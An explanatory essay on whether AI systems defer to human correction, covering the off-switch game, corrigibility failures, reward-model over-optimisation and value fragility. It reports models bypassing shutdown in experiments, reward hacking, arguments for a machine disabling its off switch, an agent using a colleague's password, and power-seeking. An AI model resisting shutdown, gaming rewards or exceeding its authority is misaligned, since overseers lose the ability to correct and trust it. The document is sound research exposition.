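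According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early assistance games were tiny, with about ten possible reward functions or fewer and goals such as collecting lemons. The paper's own environment has about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and a machine to each learn to play well over many rounds, even if the person's private state changes between rounds. This work makes assistance games easier to solve, but somebody still has to supply the list of possible reward functions and the prior. Spizzirri's objection that a person may have no ranking to discover applies to games of any size.

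### Why an uncertain machine leaves its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem of control to one decision. A machine considering an action can go ahead without giving the person a chance to object, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the machine off.

Suppose the machine is considering whether to delete the old folder on the sister's laptop. Deleting it is worth 10 to her with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. If she reliably stops the machine when she wants to keep the folder, and only then, its three options are worth

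- acting: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The machine gains 5 by waiting, because she prevents the one mistake that matters. It waits because its goal is to do what is best for her, and she has information about that which it lacks, so it needs no separate rule to obey her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Let U be the action's value to the person. If she is reliable, the gain from waiting over the machine's next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

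gain = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

For the folder, the two quantities are 9 and 5, so the gain is 5. Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse. If the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better, no matter how confident it is that the action is good.

The gain from waiting may be very small, though. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes a machine deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman called Alice. It considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would want the booking. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting is worth 40.5. The machine was just as confident about the folder, but here it gains only a tenth as much by waiting because even the worst hotel would do little harm.

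People also make mistakes with off switches. Suppose the sister makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not she wants the folder deleted. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 50 = 9 − 14e

Waiting is worth more than the 4 from acting as long as e is below 5/14, or about 36 per cent. If she gets it wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 2, and the machine would serve her better by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

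The more confident the machine is, the less human error it will tolerate.

| Machine's confidence that she wants the folder deleted | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if she is reliable | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 4 | 9 | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | 0 |

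A machine that is certain what its user wants sees no gain in waiting for her approval, and expects to lose by waiting if she could make a mistake. This does no harm if its certainty is justified. But if it is certain and right only nine times in ten, it will delete the folder at once, expecting a payoff of 10 and getting 4 on average, when checking with her could have raised the average to 9. Its false certainty removes its reason to accept correction. Spouses are overconfident about each other too, but a machine may be able to stop its user from objecting, which a spouse usually can't do.

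Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most useful when it was calibrated, meaning that its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine doubt everything. An underconfident machine asks about things it should simply do, and it loses more usefulness as its options increase.

They also worked out what makes the switch informative. If the machine's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

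gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × P(C)

Here, s measures how much more likely she is to let the machine go ahead as the action gets better for her, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules its best guess. If lightning could trip the switch but she couldn't, s would be zero and waiting would have a downside and no benefit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

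The argument therefore relies on a normative assumption that people tend to press the switch when the action would be bad for them. A machine that started by assuming the sister chooses what she doesn't want would take "stop" as a reason to continue.

In these games the machine's uncertainty is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine instead uses the preferences a person reports to learn what she wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) build on that model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that the machine always stays under the person's supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the machine stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A learning method that produces a single best guess is not enough,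 even if the guess is usually good.

### When obedience costs something

Someone who can correct a machine can also give it bad orders. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies machines that receive a series of orders, infer from them what the person wants, and decide each time whether to obey.

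They proved that if she sometimes gives the wrong order, and the machine's model of her is correct, then the best machine does better than one that always obeys. It eventually learns her preferences well enough to follow her orders only when they are best for her. Its advantage over the obedient machine is larger when she makes more mistakes.

But the machine's model may leave out something the sister cares about. Suppose she never wants to lose the only copy of a file, but the machine considers only a file's age and size. Her orders to keep some old, large files will look like mistakes. In simulations, machines with missing features like this obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did well in the end. So it is safer to give a machine too many features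 to consider than too few.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a machine to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing features. The machine estimates those preferences by maximum likelihood, which means it chooses the preferences that make her orders most probable. After hearing a single order, such a machine should nearly always agree with it. So it can begin with a trial period in which it obeys every order and checks whether it would have agreed with each one if it had heard no others. If it often disagrees, its model is probably wrong and it should go on obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results of machines with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

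### When the machine starts from the wrong assumptions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends the point about wrong models. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) The argument for deference may fail when a machine has gone wrong in a way its designers didn't foresee, which is when people most need an off switch.

In his example, a machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain what she wants, but both figures are better than 1, so nothing she tells it will change its choice. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of the total, she loses 50. Across all cases, that averages to a loss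 of 2.5, when the most she could gain is 2. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine rates both 2 and 54 above being switched off, which is worth 0.

She does better if the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command. She can tell it to take the safe route, and then to shut down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But the machine will avoid the place where the command works if it can reach its goal another way. Rewarding it for shutting down may make it shut down even when nothing is wrong with it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small part that programmers can verify, rather than on the machine having the right prior and reward model.

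Neth shows that even a machine with a good prior may have reason not to wait, for example because it might mishear Alice. In the hotel case, waiting gains so little that the machine would do better to book at once if it mistook yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Free information can't make the expected result worse for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. But exact Bayesian updating can take so much computation that no realistic machine could be certain of doing it. Designers might also prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine will sometimes refuse information that could mislead it. These points refute the claim that an uncertain machine will *always* defer, but they don't show that it would often refuse to.

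Shah agrees with Carey that a machine with wrong beliefs about the reward would probably ignore a command to shut down. But he thinks this objection is worrying only if designers can't give a machine even a reasonable prior, which he calls "quite a strong claim". According to Shah, Russell answers that a machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the data badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation.

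Russell's answer works well for mistakes that evidence can expose. It would help the machine that knew only about the age and size of files, because the sister's orders would keep differing from its predictions. It doesn't help with the reversed account of the sister, because watching her can never make that account less likely than it was at the start.

### A machine that has learned all it can

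In the off-switch game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch, a limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the machine had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the machine could find out exactly what the sister wants by reading her old emails. It would then delete the folder only if she wanted it deleted, which is worth 9 on average. If she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting for her is worth only 7.6. So a machine acting purely for her benefit should keep her away from the switch until it has read the emails.

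Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, develops this objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that defers because people know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned what they know. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down. Doubts that no evidence can settle won't make it defer either, because it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities as if that were its fixed objective. If, after seeing all the evidence, it still thought people were equally likely to want paperclips or staples, it would probably fill half the universe with each.

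Shah replies that this is a problem only if the machine ends up with the wrong beliefs. If its beliefs are right, by the time it has nothing left to learn it will know that people don't want to die and want to be happy, and it should act well without supervision. Yudkowsky accepts that. He says that if anyone could write a prior that evidence would reliably update to true human values, people could tell the machine to improve itself as fast as it could, but he denies that anyone knows how to write one.

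Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how good a prior designers can provide. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates Yudkowsky's worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. The AI is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, but only about their favourite colour, so it could ask people about colours for years without finding out that they don't want the paperclips.

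Shah also doubts that disabling the switch must be disastrous. A machine that expected to learn more later might disable it and then do nothing until it had worked out how to be useful. This reply is fair if the machine knows that doing nothing is safe, but it would need to have learned that somehow.

### When the person sees less than the machine

Even without wrong priors or human error, a machine can have a reason not to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a machine helps a woman delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth

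| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits for her decision, she should allow the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and stop it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. This plan averages 1 over all four cases. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Legacy code can do little damage, and if the machine asked about it, she would stop it on version 1.0, the only version where it works. So under the best plan, the machine sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

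The obvious remedy is for the machine to tell her which code it has. She would then allow only the combinations that work, which averages 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. But with partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited message, the best plan in some of their examples has the machine defer less.

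This objection seems the most relevant to ordinary software, because an agent that has read thousands of files will always know things its user doesn't. When it asks for her approval, it needs to tell her enough for her to make an informed decision.

### Putting the instruction to stop first

An AI that defers to a person because it is uncertain will do so only while the person knows something useful, so some researchers have looked for another basis for deference. One obstacle is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Suppose an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways and it cares about its shutdown button only because of what pressing it leads to. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will press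 the button itself. Benavoli and colleagues note that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other.

One proposal is to make the machine's preference depend on what the person says. If she says "shut down", shutting down is better, and if she says "carry on", carrying on is better. Her instruction also has lexical priority, which means it comes before everything else, as the first letter of a word comes before the second in alphabetical order. With an ordinary penalty of 100 for ignoring an instruction to stop, the machine would still do better by finishing a task worth 1,000. Under lexical priority, no task is valuable enough to outweigh the instruction.

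This rule would make the machine stop even after it had learned everything it could. But Benavoli and colleagues admit that the rule would be hard to learn from data about people's preferences, and a machine that learned it wrongly would have the same problem as the one in Carey's example.

### What developers tell their systems

Companies build their current systems by training language models, not by solving assistance games. They also publish documents that describe how the models should behave, and two of these deal directly with guessing what people want.

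Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should look for the aim behind a request and the user's unstated standards, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also tell models to consider what the user probably means. They more strongly favour acting on a sensible guess and stating the assumption, unless the request is unclear and a wrong guess could have serious consequences.

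The constitution and the Model Spec are closer on irreversible actions. According to the constitution, stopping for human confirmation is generally most likely to be justified just before a destructive action. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask without halting, or make choices that people can reverse. The Model Spec tells agents to be cautious when a user's goals are unclear, to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low, and to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. Both documents in effect apply the threshold rule without numbers, since they require more confidence when a mistake would be worse and less when a question would be a nuisance.

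The constitution departs from Russell's approach in one respect. Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and doesn't want this priority to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. This addresses the problem Yudkowsky describes, because a model that followed the constitution would still accept correction after it became sure it was right.

A model may not follow a rule even when the rule is stated clearly. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they began the next one. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism and kept working, even when clearly instructed to allow shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when this instruction was in the system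 prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. The experiments don't show why the models behaved this way, and all three named models now have successors.

A model that asks questions only when it is unsure needs an accurate measure of its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken alone. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. By then an agent may already have done a lot of work based on an early guess, so it could continue confidently when a question would be most useful.

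They also show that an agent can be well calibrated at each step and still give a poor idea of whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure of each of ten steps, and right 95 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten steps right about 60 per cent of the time. If they always occur together, because one misunderstanding makes every step wrong, it will succeed 95 per cent of the time. A user deciding whether to let the agent work alone needs to know which case applies, and she can't work that out from its confidence at each step.

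### Knowing, caring and being authorised

To act well for someone, an AI has to estimate what they want, be motivated to help them get it, and have their permission. People can also meet some of these conditions without the others. A con artist may know what his victim wants and use it against her. A devoted friend may care a great deal and guess wrong. A neighbour may know that you'd like your hedge cut, and wish you well, but still need your permission to cut it.

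In a short story by Yudkowsky, quoted in the forum post *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?*, an AI knows exactly how people would have wanted it to be programmed but says "I was not programmed to care". The post argues that such an accident is unlikely, because programmers who could make a machine understand so much could simply have told it to become what people would have wanted. A greater worry, according to the post, is a machine that is brilliant at computer security and planning wars but worse than humans at understanding what people want.

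The post itself raises the difficulty that programmers may have to give the machine its aims before it can understand such an instruction. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the machine and the person share the same payoff, but it doesn't explain how to build such a machine. Shah points to *inner alignment*, the problem that a system may end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. Better estimates of human preferences wouldn't fix that, and might only make such a system better at telling people what they want to hear.

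Permission to act is a separate issue. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, analyses assistants that work for someone continuously and decide for themselves whether to act, ask, wait or do nothing. Ferreira says that such an assistant needs a *mandate*, an authorisation that sets out what it may do on a person's behalf and that the person can withdraw. Holding the mandate is separate from controlling the machine, so a customer may hold the mandate while the company that runs the assistant has the power to shut it down. If the customer withdraws the mandate, the assistant may keep running, but it no longer has authority to act for her.

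An agent can exceed its authority even when it understands exactly what its user wants. Suppose a woman asks an agent to fix a fault on her website, and it finds her colleague's password and uses it to repair the server. She wanted the fault fixed and may be pleased with the result, but neither she nor her colleague authorised the agent to use that password.

An agent will often have to estimate what it has permission to do, because nobody can list every case in advance. When the sister says "clear some space on my laptop", she may or may not mean the old folder too. The evidence that matters is what she said, what she has let the agent do before, and whose files they are. Being sure that she would say yes isn't enough, just as a surgeon who is sure a patient would agree must still ask before operating.

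## Whether powerful optimisation demands more than a good estimate

The machine on the sister's laptop was considering a single folder. A more powerful system could compare millions of possible actions and take the one it estimated to be best for her. Many people who worry about AI think this raises the standard its estimates must meet. A friend who is slightly wrong about what you want will usually do something slightly disappointing, but a system that picks the highest estimate from so many options may pick the action whose value it has overestimated most.

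### Picking the highest estimate also picks errors

Suppose each option has a true value to the sister, and the machine's estimate is that value plus an error. Values and errors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The machine takes the option with the highest estimate. On average, this happens:

| Options searched | Estimated value of its pick | True value of its pick | True value of the best option |
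|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The top-ranked option usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the machine overrates it. Values and errors vary equally here, so on average half of the winning estimate is error. The overestimate grows from about 1.8 to 2.7 as the search widens, but the sister still does better with the wider search.

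A machine that knew how large its errors tended to be could halve every estimate. It would pick the same option but no longer overestimate its value. This correction matters when the machine has to decide whether to act at all. Suppose an option must be worth more than 2 to her to justify acting. The best-looking of 100 options seems well worth taking at an estimated 3.5, but its true value is 1.8, so she would be better off if the machine did nothing.

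A search of any size is safe if no estimate is far wrong. Suppose no estimate is off by more than 1. The best option then looks at most 1 worse than it is. The machine picks an option that looks at least as good, and that option is at most 1 worse than it looks. So the machine's pick is at most 2 worse than the best option. The danger comes from errors that are small on average but very large in a few places, because a thorough search will find those places.

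### When a few errors are enormous

Suppose a bug adds an extra error, anywhere between 0 and 1,000, to one estimate in a thousand. Among 100 options, there is a 90 per cent chance that the bug affects none of them, and the machine's pick is worth about 1.6 on average. Among 10,000 options, the bug affects about ten, and the machine picks the one with the largest error, almost regardless of its true value. The pick is then worth practically 0, no better than an option chosen at random.

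These errors act much like heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that selecting for ever higher estimates can eventually produce no improvement if the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than it does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, like those in the table, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the selected option keeps rising as the search gets more demanding.

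The most likely source of an extreme estimate depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, an estimate of 5.4 is about 1,500 times as likely to come from a value of 2.7 and an error of 2.7 as from a value of 0 and an error of 5.4. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme estimate is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a good option with a moderate error.

Developers of language models often try to limit such errors by penalising a model for straying far from its original behaviour during training. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is large if the trained model often does things the original would hardly ever do. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a model could give its usual answers except for one in 10,000, which mistakenly scores a million. Its average score would rise by 100, though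 its behaviour would hardly have changed and its users would gain nothing.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which score answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A direct search for very high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause the problem. These results are fairly reassuring about those two models, but the proof that light tails are safe also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are.

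In one of their examples, the errors in the estimates average zero at every level of true value. The errors are large for mediocre options, worth between −1 and 1, and every other option is estimated exactly. A wide search will then nearly always pick an overrated mediocre option, even though it also covers much better options with accurate estimates.

### Objectives that leave something out

A machine may also have no estimate of something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value of an outcome is the sum of these four amounts. Resources are limited, so the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise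 only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first. It peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. But the system's own score counts only revenue and engagement, so it is then 10, and the system can raise it to 14.1 by cutting diversity and well-being to zero. The true total then falls to 14.1, below the starting 16.

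If the things an objective omits can fall far below zero in value, the loss can be much larger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that leaves something out eventually makes people worse off without limit. Roughly, the conditions are that increasing any one good too far is either impossible or not worth the loss of the others, and that something omitted can get bad enough. Many goods do trade off like this. But the theorem assumes that the system keeps optimising and nobody changes its objective, and much of the practical disagreement is about whether people would let that happen.

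An AI whose objective includes everything people care about can still go wrong if it gives those things the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but weighs them differently. It might serve as many cheap meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

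A small mistake about what is valuable for its own sake can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that gets a small reward for reaching a stepping stone as well as the full reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, but the system can then get no more reward for the next 100 steps, so pursuing the goal yields about 1 per step. If the stepping stone wrongly gives 5 per step, the system gets more reward by staying there forever.

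A machine can have low average error and still fail in this way. In another example from Cross and colleagues, a machine controls two railway switches, and one of the four settings makes two trains collide. The machine rates the other three settings exactly as people do but rates the collision highest. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a machine that was wrong about only one of them could still choose a crash.

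Cross and colleagues proved a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. However small an error rate developers insist on, some set of values would pass their test and still lead a powerful enough optimiser to the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. For example, a machine that had learned to avoid every near-collision would be unlikely to favour collisions. But a low average error alone doesn't rule out such values.

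### What happens to learned reward models

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually ask people to choose between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested what happens as this optimisation increases. They used one reward model in place of human judges, so that they could check the "true" score of any answer. They then optimised against other reward models trained on its choices. As optimisation moved the answers further from those of the original model, the true score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of that difference, and then fell.

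The rising part of that curve resembles the table of normal errors. Searching 10,000 options instead of 100 increases the KL divergence from about 3.6 to 8.2. The square root of the divergence goes up by about half, and so does the true value of the chosen option, from 1.8 to 2.7.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the amount of preference data matters. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a much larger model, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true score reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 choices would increase it by only about 40 per cent. Their theory implies that the KL divergence developers allow should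 grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. When a system picks the best of many answers, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, so the number of answers it searches can grow roughly in proportion to the data.

Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that even a good estimate of people's preferences may not support unlimited search. They haven't yet tested this with human judges, or by training a model instead of picking among finished answers.

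More recent experiments suggest that the decline can be steep. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained to maximise an imperfect reward. Its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points, because it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test early in training, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent while KL divergence was still below 0.01. A limit on KL divergence would have had to be extremely strict to prevent that.

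Overall results can also improve while something important gets worse. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots became more successful at their tasks but more prone to one particular failure. Researchers usually look for over-optimisation by checking whether overall results fall, and that check would have missed this failure.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that fool a reward model also tend to make answers worse, which could explain why true scores fall even if real reward models have light-tailed errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so that training against it favours apologising over helping.

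Developers can collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model as these faults appear. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but the benefit shrinks with each round.

### Whether human value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human value is so fragile that small errors can be ruinous. He has argued that a future not shaped by human values, inherited in detail, would contain almost nothing worthwhile. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, he writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", though he adds that not every blow would do this. An optimiser with all our values except our dislike of boredom, for example, might replay one perfect experience for ever. One that didn't care about consciousness might fill the future with flourishing that nobody felt.

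Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objects that these cases differ slightly from human values in a very specific way, because each leaves out an entire value. She suggests that a machine that learned from examples might get all the values roughly right. In the recommendation example, leaving out two of the four goods cut the total from 20 to 14.1. If the system includes all four but gives one 20 per cent too much weight and another 20 per cent too little, the total falls only to 19.8.

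Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that even small random changes to an exact definition of happiness would quickly destroy its worth. Carlsmith reconstructs the best argument he knows for this. Two sets of values can agree closely about familiar situations, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space of options, where the agreement may break down. The best option by one set of values may then be no better than a random arrangement of matter by the other. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it doesn't explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

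*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will probably cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. The proof assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless, and that an agent with an arbitrary goal would bring one of these about. It also assumes that the designers choose the objective without tailoring it to what the agent will discover about the world. Someone who accepts the proof but rejects these assumptions can still doubt that real systems will behave this way.

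Carlsmith points out that if the argument about extreme optimisation works, it applies to people as well, because their values differ too. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of blissful simulated experiences, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering, which an empty universe would achieve. The two groups agree about most everyday questions but disagree about extreme cases like these. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

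If small differences in values are ruinous under extreme optimisation, most people should fear a future optimised for anyone else's values almost as much as one optimised for an AI's. A person might even have to fear their own values after a book had slightly changed their mind. Perhaps people would agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and so far undefended hypothesis. He thinks many humans would produce futures far better than a universe of paperclips. If he's right, some differences in values are survivable, and knowing which ones would help us judge how close an AI's values must be. But an AI's errors could still be worse than the differences between people, who have roughly similar bodies, genes and upbringings.

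In a later essay, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a nearly worthless world, but he denies that developers need to build a system that does this. They could instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, and he thinks such systems can tolerate more error. An image classifier can be useful even though it misclassifies some strange pictures. Similarly, an AI needs to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

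Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think that attempts to build this kind of AI will also fail. Carlsmith is more hopeful, especially about AIs of intermediate ability, but he admits that an AI with some long-term goals might look for a route to power that its scruples don't rule out. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than humans and have strange motives. The disagreement is largely about whether developers can keep a system from optimising too hard, which matters more than exactly how it estimates anyone's values.

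### Searching less, hedging and going slowly

One way to limit optimisation is to stop a machine from always taking the option with the highest estimate. Cross and colleagues recommend research on *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of the options, such as the best-looking 1 per cent. If the sister's machine used that fraction with 10,000 options, it would pick at random from the best-looking 100.

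| How the machine chooses | True value with normal errors | True value when the bug affects one estimate in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate among 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Highest estimate among 10,000 | 2.7 | About 0 |
| Random pick from the top 1 per cent of 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The bug affects about ten of the hundred best-looking options, so about nine picks in ten avoid it. The drawback is that when there is no bug, the method yields 1.9 instead of 2.7. The method also limits the chance of disaster. A machine that picks at random from the top 1 per cent is at most 100 times as likely to take any particular option as one that picks at random from all of them. If one option in a million is disastrous, the chance of taking it is at most one in 10,000. But if the machine runs a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent.

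Other limits also have drawbacks. Methods that keep a language model close to the behaviour people preferred often prevent it from learning as much as it could, according to *PIRA* (2025). Developers can cap the reward so that no error can be enormous, but Kwa and colleagues note that a share-trading system with such a cap would ignore very large gains and losses. Marklund and colleagues proved that the right limit on an agent's capabilities avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, but their theorem doesn't specify where that limit is for a particular system.

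A machine can also hedge between several accounts of what people want. Suppose it assigns each of two goals a 50 per cent chance of being the right one, and the value of each grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. If it puts everything into one goal, it has an even chance of achieving the maximum value or none. If it splits the resources equally, it achieves about 71 per cent of the maximum whichever goal is right. Hedging works here because each goal has diminishing returns. If value grew in proportion to resources, splitting them would guarantee only 50 per cent, the same as the average result of putting everything into one goal.

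Extreme caution can leave the machine useless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the best protection against the worst thing a system with an incomplete objective could do is to switch it off immediately, which guarantees a value of zero. Like the earlier bound on regret, this guarantee covers possibilities that may be extremely unlikely.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. With a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 50, the brother who couldn't ask had to be 83 per cent sure before deleting the folder, but that figure assumed that doing nothing would cause no loss. If a machine faces the same benefit and possible loss, but waiting would cause a loss of 20, perhaps because a patient is getting worse, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure. A machine that required certainty would always wait, despite the harm this caused.

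An AI needs less confidence before taking a reversible step, because a mistake does less harm. If someone can undo the deletion with a loss of only 1, the threshold falls from 83 per cent to 9 per cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people can keep correcting a system whose objective is always incomplete. The designers of the recommendation system could watch the four goods and change its objective once all of them reached 5. The system has to avoid waste, change things slowly enough for people to respond, and let people change its objective. The off-switch game dealt with the last of these conditions. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the system also leaves alone whatever its current objective doesn't mention, repeated corrections lead to the best possible outcome.

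In practice, people may notice the damage too late, since community well-being is hard to measure. Nobody can write a complete list of the things a system should leave alone, and some actions, such as surgery, can't be done in small reversible steps. If a project needs 1,000 steps and a person takes a day to review each one, the reviews alone will take nearly three years, and the reviewers may stop reading carefully long before the end.
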